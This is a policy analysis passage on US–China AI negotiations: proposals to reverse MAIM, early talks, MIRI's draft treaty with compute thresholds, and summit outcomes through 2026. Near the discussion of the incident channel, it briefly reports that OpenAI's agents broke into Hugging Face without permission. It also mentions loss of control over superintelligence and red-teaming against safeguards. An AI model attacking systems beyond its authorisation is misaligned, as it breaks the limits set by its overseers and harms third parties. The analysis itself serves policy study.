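RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that reverse MAIM's advice. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and harden its data centres, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks. He argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. Under his plan, each country's AI projects could likewise survive an attack.

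In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

Both proposals suit a world in which AI improves in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, because neither country would then face a single moment when it had to act or lose everything. If one country did pull far ahead in a few months, a promise not to attack would run into the commitment problem, and hardened data centres would look like preparation for a breakout. Resilience also would not stop a country from losing control of its own superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors would at least give other countries a way to interfere.

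### China threatens war over an American lead

Scher and Thiergart's study of inspection methods, written at MIRI, ends with three short stories about the future. In one, an American company working with the government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to set off an intelligence explosion, and threatens war if development continues.

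Washington gives in to avoid a war that might become nuclear. It agrees to slow down and lets China check that it has done so. The monitoring applies mostly to the United States, because China has little compute to monitor. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

This is nearly the reverse of the leader's offer, because the United States restrains its own project and China may receive benefits anyway. The American lead is large in both cases, but here China acts while it can still do serious damage, and Washington believes the threat.

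Scher and Thiergart consider the story plausible but do not predict it. Early 2026 passed without such a system or threat. Mythos Preview alarmed Beijing that spring, but the two governments responded by discussing an emergency channel. Their response is only weak evidence against the story, because Mythos was far less capable than the system in the story.

The story suggests that China's leverage could rise with the American lead and then fall. When the lead is small, China has little reason to risk a war over it. As the lead grows, China has more to fear and its threat becomes easier to believe. If the United States became able to disarm China, the threat would lose its force. Under a lead-first strategy, the United States would have to pass through the middle of this range, where a lead of 18 or 24 months might put it, before it could dictate terms. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence,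 the United States would never become able to disarm China, although China would then have less reason to make the threat at all.

The threat might also fail. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, and that American politicians might reject even a settlement that served their interests, for fear of looking weak. He expects a deal to be easier if China limits its own AI as well.

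China would soon have to admit inspectors in any case. Suppose the United States stopped completely and China had a quarter as much compute, the most it could have if the United States had 80% of the world's chips. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, better algorithms would let China match the American system in a little over nine months. Washington would therefore want inspectors in China well before then, and would have to insist on them in the original agreement, while it still had a lead to give up in exchange.

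## How talks before a decisive lead are supposed to work

Supporters of early engagement want the two governments to negotiate while each still has something to fear from the other's success. They disagree about what the talks should produce. Some want the governments to exchange methods for testing models, some want them to discuss the pace of AI development, and some want them to ban superintelligence. But they all think waiting for a larger American lead would make agreement harder.

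### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A government that doesn't know whether it will be ahead has reason to want rules that are fair to both the leader and the follower. One example is the defensive catch-up period that China Books Review proposes, in which a country that builds a dangerously capable model gives others time to repair their systems. Suppose the country that built the model loses 2 units of value by waiting and the other country gains 5. A country with probability q of building the next such model can expect to gain 5(1 − q) − 2q, or 5 − 7q, from the rule. It should accept if q is below about 71%, so the United States and China can both expect to gain if the American chance of building that model is between 29% and 71%.

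If the American chance is 90%, the United States expects to lose 1.3 under the rule and China expects to gain 4.3. The United States would no longer have reason to accept the rule on its own, but China could still win its consent by offering some other concession.

These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on what each government believes. If each thought it had an 80% chance of being first, both would refuse. That is a real possibility, since Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead and McGuire thinks China expects to catch up. The United States is also likely to build the next dangerous model because it leads by four to nine months. The rule should therefore appeal to Washington mainly if it worries about later models.

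Aschenbrenner objects that the same uncertainty would tempt both governments to cheat. How much this matters depends on the agreement. A government might gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking a limit on training, but not by cheating on an exchange of test methods.

### What gets harder with time

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023) that the United States and China had a narrow window to agree on guidelines because only they could then train the most sophisticated models.

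*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) describes a different window for talks, which would close once Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI. They think China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that both governments are tightening control over frontier AI and that Beijing is considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Such controls could help keep dangerous models from terrorists, but they would also make Chinese laboratories more secretive and so harder to inspect later.

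The technical reasons for haste are stronger. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because until then they only have to control training. Once the model exists, they also have to control who runs it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and controlling its use would require more intrusive inspections. Each year of delay also adds more chips that inspectors would have to find. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think governments may build them as they grasp what superintelligence would mean for their power.

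Waiting has sometimes helped politically, however. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) considers 2026 a much better time for talks than 2024 because China has begun to take extreme risks seriously. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say Beijing may also reconsider its opposition to a slowdown if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Governments may therefore become more willing to sign an agreement as it becomes harder to enforce.

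Diplomacy is also slow. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the joint statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes the delay partly to China's suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk, and partly to Beijing's reluctance to be seen to differ from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

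Inspection methods may take longer still. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to check compliance. Leicht and Singer call the science of AI verification "nascent". A government that began this work only after winning the race would probably have no reliable way to check compliance with the deal it offered.

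This is a good reason to start technical work and regular meetings early, but not necessarily to make early concessions. McGuire, who wants maximum pressure, would also accept a regular dialogue limited to safety.

### Talks as a signal of intent

China is more likely to take preventive action if it expects the United States to use AI against the Communist Party. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Party's rule. They think Chinese leaders would then have more room to take precautions with AI. Frightened leaders might instead cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or merge China's AI companies into one national champion.

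A government that did plan to undermine the Party would offer the same reassurance, so Beijing would have little reason to believe words alone. Brundage and Werner also suggest that Washington pay to repair security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. That would be more convincing, because people in China use the same software and each repair would leave American hackers one fewer flaw to exploit.

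In August 2026, a post by China's state television broadcaster asked for similar proof, saying that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove them "equally effective against its own companies". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has already mostly done so. In June, Washington put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. Washington's unpublished framework for releasing models exempts Chinese open-weight models. Because American officials adopted these measures for domestic reasons, Beijing may find them more credible than gestures designed to impress it.

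Hostile language can draw attention away from an offer. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares Chinese reactions to several American calls for slower AI development. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that combined a similar proposal with calls for tighter export controls and warnings about the Chinese Communist Party. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and state media mostly attacked his remarks about China rather than the slowdown proposal. The essay also attracted much more attention in the United States than the earlier statements, so its tone may not fully explain the difference.

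The opposite risk is that Beijing reads an early offer to talk as weakness. Some Chinese experts already believe that Washington seeks guardrails only when its lead is small, and they might advise their government to wait for better terms.

### Contact and shared methods of testing

Some dangers threaten both countries, whichever one leads in AI. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that someone could use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid from Dalian, Dallas or Delhi. Losing control of an AI system could also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Party worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, a larger American lead would make China more interested in American safety practices,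 though not necessarily in accepting American terms.

Chinese leaders have expressed similar concerns. In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, Xi said governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the technology the article warned about. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

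Knight and Singer want the two countries to exchange methods for finding and reducing such risks. The countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix it, and compare designs for laboratory studies. In one design, researchers with different levels of experience try to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous compound, and the organisers measure whether AI helps them more than published papers do. Each country would withhold the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, any specialist biological knowledge, and anything that depends on access to the model's inner workings.

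The obvious objection to talks is that China would learn something useful for building AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the danger depends on the area of cooperation. Singer recommends that the US government ask frontier developers what it can safely discuss, while remembering that the developers have their own interests. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say the talks would also give the US insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

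Sheehan does not expect American officials to take China's word for what it does. But if Chinese officials say they test for some danger, a detailed conversation will often reveal whether they have thought seriously about it. He thinks that without such contact, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety to win, and will feel more pressure to do the same.

Knight and Singer offer a precedent from genetics. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, and brought many of its rules into line with European and North American ones, at least on paper. It did this without a treaty. But gene-edited babies offered China no military advantage, so it gave up much less than it would by restraining AI.

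Advocates of contact also disagree about how ambitious it should be. Sullivan wants sustained talks between senior officials, and thinks unofficial meetings of experts are no substitute. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining and no attempt to agree on a treaty or even shared norms. Export controls would be off the agenda. The experts could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but the United States would not press China to restrict them. This version would be the easiest to start, but it would do little to stop a government determined to build superintelligence.

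### Why not trade chips for safety?

The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in May 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. McGuire expects China to use new talks the same way, by seeking a "chips for safety" trade in which it would offer promises about AI safety in return for concessions on chips.

Singer and Sheehan both favour talks but reject this trade. Sheehan argues that the work of making AI safe is complicated and never ends, and that people who do it only as a concession to a foreign government will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only such a trade, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

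The two halves of the bargain also differ in ways that favour China. Washington can count the chips it delivers but cannot easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory has become more careful. It also could not get the chips back if the laboratory later dropped its precautions.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider the trade. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that the United States should be willing to compromise on them because they have not stopped China from building powerful AI. But if the controls achieve little, relaxing them should also be worth little to Beijing. The computing shortage at Chinese companies suggests that the controls do hurt, which makes them a useful bargaining chip but also means the United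 States would lose a real advantage by giving them up.

A trade would make more sense if the chips came with monitoring. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that the two countries govern computing power "on equal terms" after a deal, instead of under one-sided American controls. China would get fairer treatment, and inspectors could check how both countries used their chips. These inspections would have to be much more intrusive than anything Singer or Sheehan proposes.

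### Talks about the pace of development

The Center for American Progress wanted the September 2026 dialogue to go beyond testing and take up how fast AI should advance. It wanted both governments to develop ways to slow AI's advance that they could use if people began to lose control of it. It did not ask either government to agree to a pause.

It proposed that the Americans start with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and take questions from the Chinese. The two governments would then set up an emergency line and a working group on pacing, with a date for its first meeting. They would also try to define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down. That phrase comes from the Chinese state television post, which said such threats should be distinguished from "merely technological competition".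 Finally, both countries would publish their latest research on controlling AI, and the two presidents would issue a joint statement.

Bessent had already given the main objection on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement might also bind the United States more tightly than China in practice, because journalists, courts and employees would expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

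This is a strong objection to slowing down without inspections, but not to the proposed talks, which would not slow anyone. The talks were meant partly to find out whether China would join a slowdown. The promise to publish research is the one most at risk of being kept by only one side. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use American research to make their open-weight models safer. The Center may underestimate the downside, since techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful.

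Defining pacing is a harder problem, and nobody has settled it. Leicht and Singer note that American companies have not yet agreed whether to limit models' capabilities, the computing power spent on research, or the share of resources that goes to new models instead of existing ones. The two governments would have to choose what to limit and then find a way to check compliance.

Chinese opinion is less hostile than the foreign ministry's response suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang find that many people in China's technology and policy circles doubt Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown is feasible, but do not reject the idea outright. In conversation, some influential policy experts expressed interest in pacing. Even *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the nationalist Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the American debate an attempt to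 contain China but also want major economies to coordinate more closely.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 goes much further. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. A technical body would carry out inspections and update the rules.

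MIRI's *Summary* describes three thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training that uses more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. New training above 10^24 would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model above 10^23. People could keep using today's models, but many developers could no longer train equivalent ones. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit for new training.

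Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. To see why MIRI chose such a low number, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Operations | Significance | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 18 days | 4 minutes |
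| 10^23 | Limit on further training | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | Limit on new training | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | More than most Claude models of 2026 used | 500 years | 1 month |

A small hidden cluster would take years to break the main limit, but a government that seized a large monitored site could train something like a current frontier model in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes a breakout faster, but they chose to keep them so that people could still run safe applications.

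Sullivan points out that missiles are much easier to count than algorithms, so the draft relies on counting chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones with help from intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run.

Counting chips would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, the computing power of 0.6 H100s could do what took 16 H100s at the start. MIRI rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a few home computers would be enough. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same drop would take less than two years.

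The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and more powerful general models. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. That assumption may already be out of date. If AI can do much of the research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it increasingly can, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models are used for.

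Enforcement is another weak point. The council decides by consensus, so if that rule covers findings of cheating, either superpower could block a finding against itself. The draft also lets members act on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, starting with sanctions and resorting to cyber or military attacks only if all else fails. Between the United States and China, this would work much like MAIM, although both governments would have better evidence from inspections and an agreed limit on what each may build.

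Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that the United States would give up its technological lead under an agreement, and that neither government is yet worried enough to sign one. They therefore suggest that the two governments start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure communication channels and give notice of large training runs. The governments would then negotiate binding limits and jointly test the inspection methods.

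### Whether a modest agreement would block a stronger one

A weak agreement could make a strong one less likely, because leaders could announce that they had dealt with the problem and the public might stop pressing them. The partial test ban of 1963 illustrates this risk. It ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had alarmed the public by spreading radioactive fallout, but both countries went on testing underground. Governments did not finish negotiating a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

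But the United States and the Soviet Union followed the test ban with a nonproliferation treaty in 1968 and the first limits on their missiles in 1972. It is hard to know whether a comprehensive ban was possible in 1963, since the two governments could not agree on inspections. If it wasn't, they lost little by accepting the partial ban.

The same question applies to AI. Sheehan, who does not expect binding agreements soon, admits that his modest approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. An exchange of test methods seems unlikely to block a stricter agreement, since it would train the experts needed for one. A joint statement by two presidents is riskier because it could look like a solution while leaving both countries free to race.

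### Using the lead before it shrinks

*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written between the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the May summit, accepts that American strength helps in negotiations but assumes that China will catch up. Anthropic's own leadership expected rivals to match Mythos within six to twelve months. If China does catch up, the United States should use its lead now to set rules that it will want China to follow later.

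Under the essay's proposal, Washington would show restraint while it was ahead and ask Beijing to promise the same if a Chinese model ever surpassed the American ones. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's hacking. Washington could also let important Chinese companies have their software checked with Mythos, under strict limits and with Anthropic's engineers running the tests. In return, China would have to show restraint.

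This plan has a commitment problem too, but with the roles reversed. The United States would hold back first, and China would have to keep its promise after it had become stronger. China would have some reason to keep it if it expected the lead to change hands again, because it would want American restraint the next time it was behind. If China expected to stay ahead, its promise would be much less credible.

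The offer of access also faces political difficulties. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who considers such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

The plan is more urgent if the American lead is shrinking, because the United States would then probably get better terms now than later. But Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking in July, and by late November some estimates showed the overall gap growing. If the gap keeps growing, Washington could wait without losing bargaining power, although China would then have more reason to resort to sabotage, as noted in the essay.

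## What American–Chinese talks have produced since 2024

Since 2024, American and Chinese presidents have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI. Neither government has agreed to limit the AI it builds.

| Meeting | Who met | Result on AI | Refused or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials | Exchange of views | Relief from chip controls |
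| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control of nuclear use | Any means of checking |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi | No new dialogue | A second round of the Geneva talks |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Decision to restart the dialogue | Agenda, chip controls |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Regular dialogue, incident channel | What counts as an incident |
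| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | Definitions, chip controls |

### Why Geneva produced so little

Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council and now at Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides discussed technical risks and global governance but announced no agreement, and afterward they published separate summaries.

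McGuire blames the Chinese diplomats, saying they used the meeting to complain about chip controls. China's summary partly supports his account, because it included a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

Chinese officials had some reason to treat AI safety and chip controls as one subject. Washington had tightened its chip controls in October 2023, a month before the presidents agreed to talk about AI risks, so Beijing could suspect that the talks were another way to slow China down. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an essay by three research assistants, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

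Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argues instead in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it had some by May 2026. He had recently met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. They all complained about export controls, then about limits on renting chips remotely, then about the blacklisting of Chinese companies. They then asked to talk less about competition and more about managing risk. Beall took this as a sign that American pressure was working.

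But the United States already had much of this leverage in 2024. It had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese diplomats at the 2024 talks in Geneva complained about the restrictions. Beall's contacts made the same complaint two years later, but he does not report that any of them offered to limit Chinese AI in return for looser restrictions.

McGuire's account also weakens the case that pressure brought China back to talks, because he writes that Beijing "has long sought such a dialogue". According to an essay from Fudan University, the planned second round lapsed after Trump took office in 2025. The essay may be biased towards blaming Washington, but McGuire has no such inclination. If both accounts are right, talks became possible in 2026 mostly because Washington's position changed.

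### Lima and Busan

The statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima required neither government to give up much. A president who let software decide whether to start a nuclear war would lose control over his own country's survival, so each had a good reason to keep the promise whatever the other did. China would have had the same reason if it had been ahead in AI, so the statement didn't depend on an American lead.

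The statement didn't depend on inspections either, which could hardly establish whether a general or a program would make the decision in a crisis. McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts it can be a model for agreements to constrain China's AI development. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

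The Busan meeting concerned trade. China suspended for a year its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronics and weapons. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The two presidents did not revive the Geneva talks.

Busan is still relevant to the lead-first strategy because Washington did relax an export restriction there, in exchange for minerals and without any promises about AI safety. China still had leverage eleven months later, when ABC News reported that the White House was trying to restore rare-earth shipments to what it considered appropriate levels. A lead in AI would have to outweigh such pressure before the United States could dictate terms.

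### From Beijing to Washington

Trump said after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Neither side published an agenda. Fudan University points out that Bessent's protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors had the advantage of giving the two governments a common enemy. It also let them avoid discussing how they might use AI against each other.

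Bessent attributed the talks to the American lead and told CNBC that the lead was why China was interested in guardrails. The Fudan essay draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his interview, that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer for the first time.

His remark contains a claim about each government. The one about the United States is plausible. An American president may find it easier to talk when his country is ahead because he is less likely to look weak, which would help explain why an administration with little interest in AI talks changed its mind. The claim about China is harder to accept if Beijing had wanted a dialogue for years.

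The next discussion of AI took place during trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

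This arrangement gives AI regular attention from officials senior enough to make decisions. But it puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and farm purchases, and McGuire and Sheehan both warn against trading safety promises for other concessions. The AI talks might also collapse if the trade truce did. In September the two presidents extended the truce by only two months.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed three days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council expected it "in November". The Chinese text keeps the term "AI", although the White House said China had accepted the new name.

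The presidents also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who thought regular contact between the two countries' officials and soldiers might stabilize the relationship more than the presidents' friendship could.

### What the incident channel would carry

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither government has published a definition of such an incident. Washington might argue that the system would not have required it to warn Beijing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because the attack did not threaten China. Beijing might disagree, because agents that attack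 one company without permission could attack another anywhere.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording left room for judgement, but an officer on duty would have known roughly when to call.

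A definition would not ensure that anyone answered a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a line for such calls. An AI channel will be useful only if Beijing believes that answering is in its interest.

China would probably receive more warnings than it gave through a channel for reporting AI accidents, because the most capable models are American and the first serious accidents with them are therefore likely to happen in American laboratories. Washington would gain mainly by preventing a panicked Chinese response, and by getting warnings about Chinese models as they improve. The channel is an odd example of a concession won by strength, because the American lead gives the United States more to disclose.

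Soon after the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in remarks quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

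The two governments can still exchange warnings despite this disagreement, but a binding agreement would be harder. Kratsios's words seem to rule out anything like MIRI's draft treaty, with its international inspectors, though not a treaty between two countries. If China insisted on a role for the United Nations, talks could stall before the two governments discussed any limits.

### Selling some chips and blocking others

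The Trump administration has not applied maximum pressure. In May 2026 it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in all. The buyers have to accept conditions from January, under which the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. According to an essay from Fudan University, these conditions made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. The essay also argues that by accepting them, China would recognise Washington's right to set the rules.

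Trump first said the chips "didn't come up" with Xi in Beijing, then said they did and that "something could happen on that". He said China had chosen not to approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. In November, Bessent again noted a shortage of Chinese orders.

If Chinese companies are as short of computing power as American officials believe, this is a discouraging sign for the lead-first strategy. China seems willing to accept slower progress to avoid depending on the United States, and the leader's offer would make it far more dependent. But Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, so they may not have needed the H200s much.

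On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close off that alternative. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The department also added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it finishes considering public comments. Tang's Associated Press report says the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it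 takes effect after 90 days.

If Chinese companies order more H200s once they can no longer rent better chips, their earlier reluctance was probably commercial. If orders stay low, Beijing is probably putting independence first.

Washington issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, which makes it look like a bargaining tactic, but domestic events could also explain it. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House had already passed a bill to restrict remote access, and senators were seeking tougher controls.

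Xi met Trump as planned despite the new restrictions. Such restrictions don't automatically end talks, though some supporters of engagement might fear they do. But Xi had other reasons to attend, including tariffs, Taiwan and his role as host of the Asia-Pacific summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

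### The promise about military AI

Bessent announced the main result of the Shenzhen meeting in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", meaning AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

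China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Beijing may have left it out of a short summary, or may regard the exchange as a shared sentiment rather than a commitment. By contrast, the Fudan essay describes the same promise at Lima that American officials do.

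Bessent's two phrases would also lead to different rules. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would ban automatic systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A rule covering only major actions would probably allow them, but the two governments would still have to decide what "major" means. "Involvement" is just as unclear, since an officer who has ten minutes to approve 600 targets chosen by AI is involved in every strike but has only one second to consider each.

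Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, and when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper report based on Reuters. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the promise would work.

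If both governments confirmed and kept the promise, it would be evidence against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are the only case where they would give up the military advantages of AI. So far it is not evidence either way, because neither government has named a system it would change or abandon. The promise would also be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because an army could show inspectors a weapon that waits for an officer's approval and remove that step with a software update the next day.

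### What the American lead contributed

None of the publicly known results of the talks required China to give up an AI capability. The Lima statement did not depend on the American lead, and the incident channel would be useful to China whichever country was ahead. The lead probably helped make Washington comfortable enough to talk. It also gave the United States chips to sell, but Chinese companies ordered few of them.

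McGuire could reply that he would expect this from a lead of about eight months, and that the United States has never closed every loophole, as he proposes, for long enough to see the effect. The November rule is a step towards that policy. He would still have to explain why a larger lead would make China accept limits when the present one has brought only the kind of contact China already wanted.

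Supporters of early talks have a better record than those who would wait for a decisive lead, but only on modest aims. The two governments agreed to a warning channel while the AI race was still undecided, and they kept meeting as the United States tightened its controls. Supporters have not shown that talks lead to shared testing, let alone limits on development. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be the first result with much technical content.

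It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November, and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate session between technical or working-level officials. They may count the presidents' conversation as the November round, in which case they met the deadline without bringing together the people who could compare tests or define an incident.

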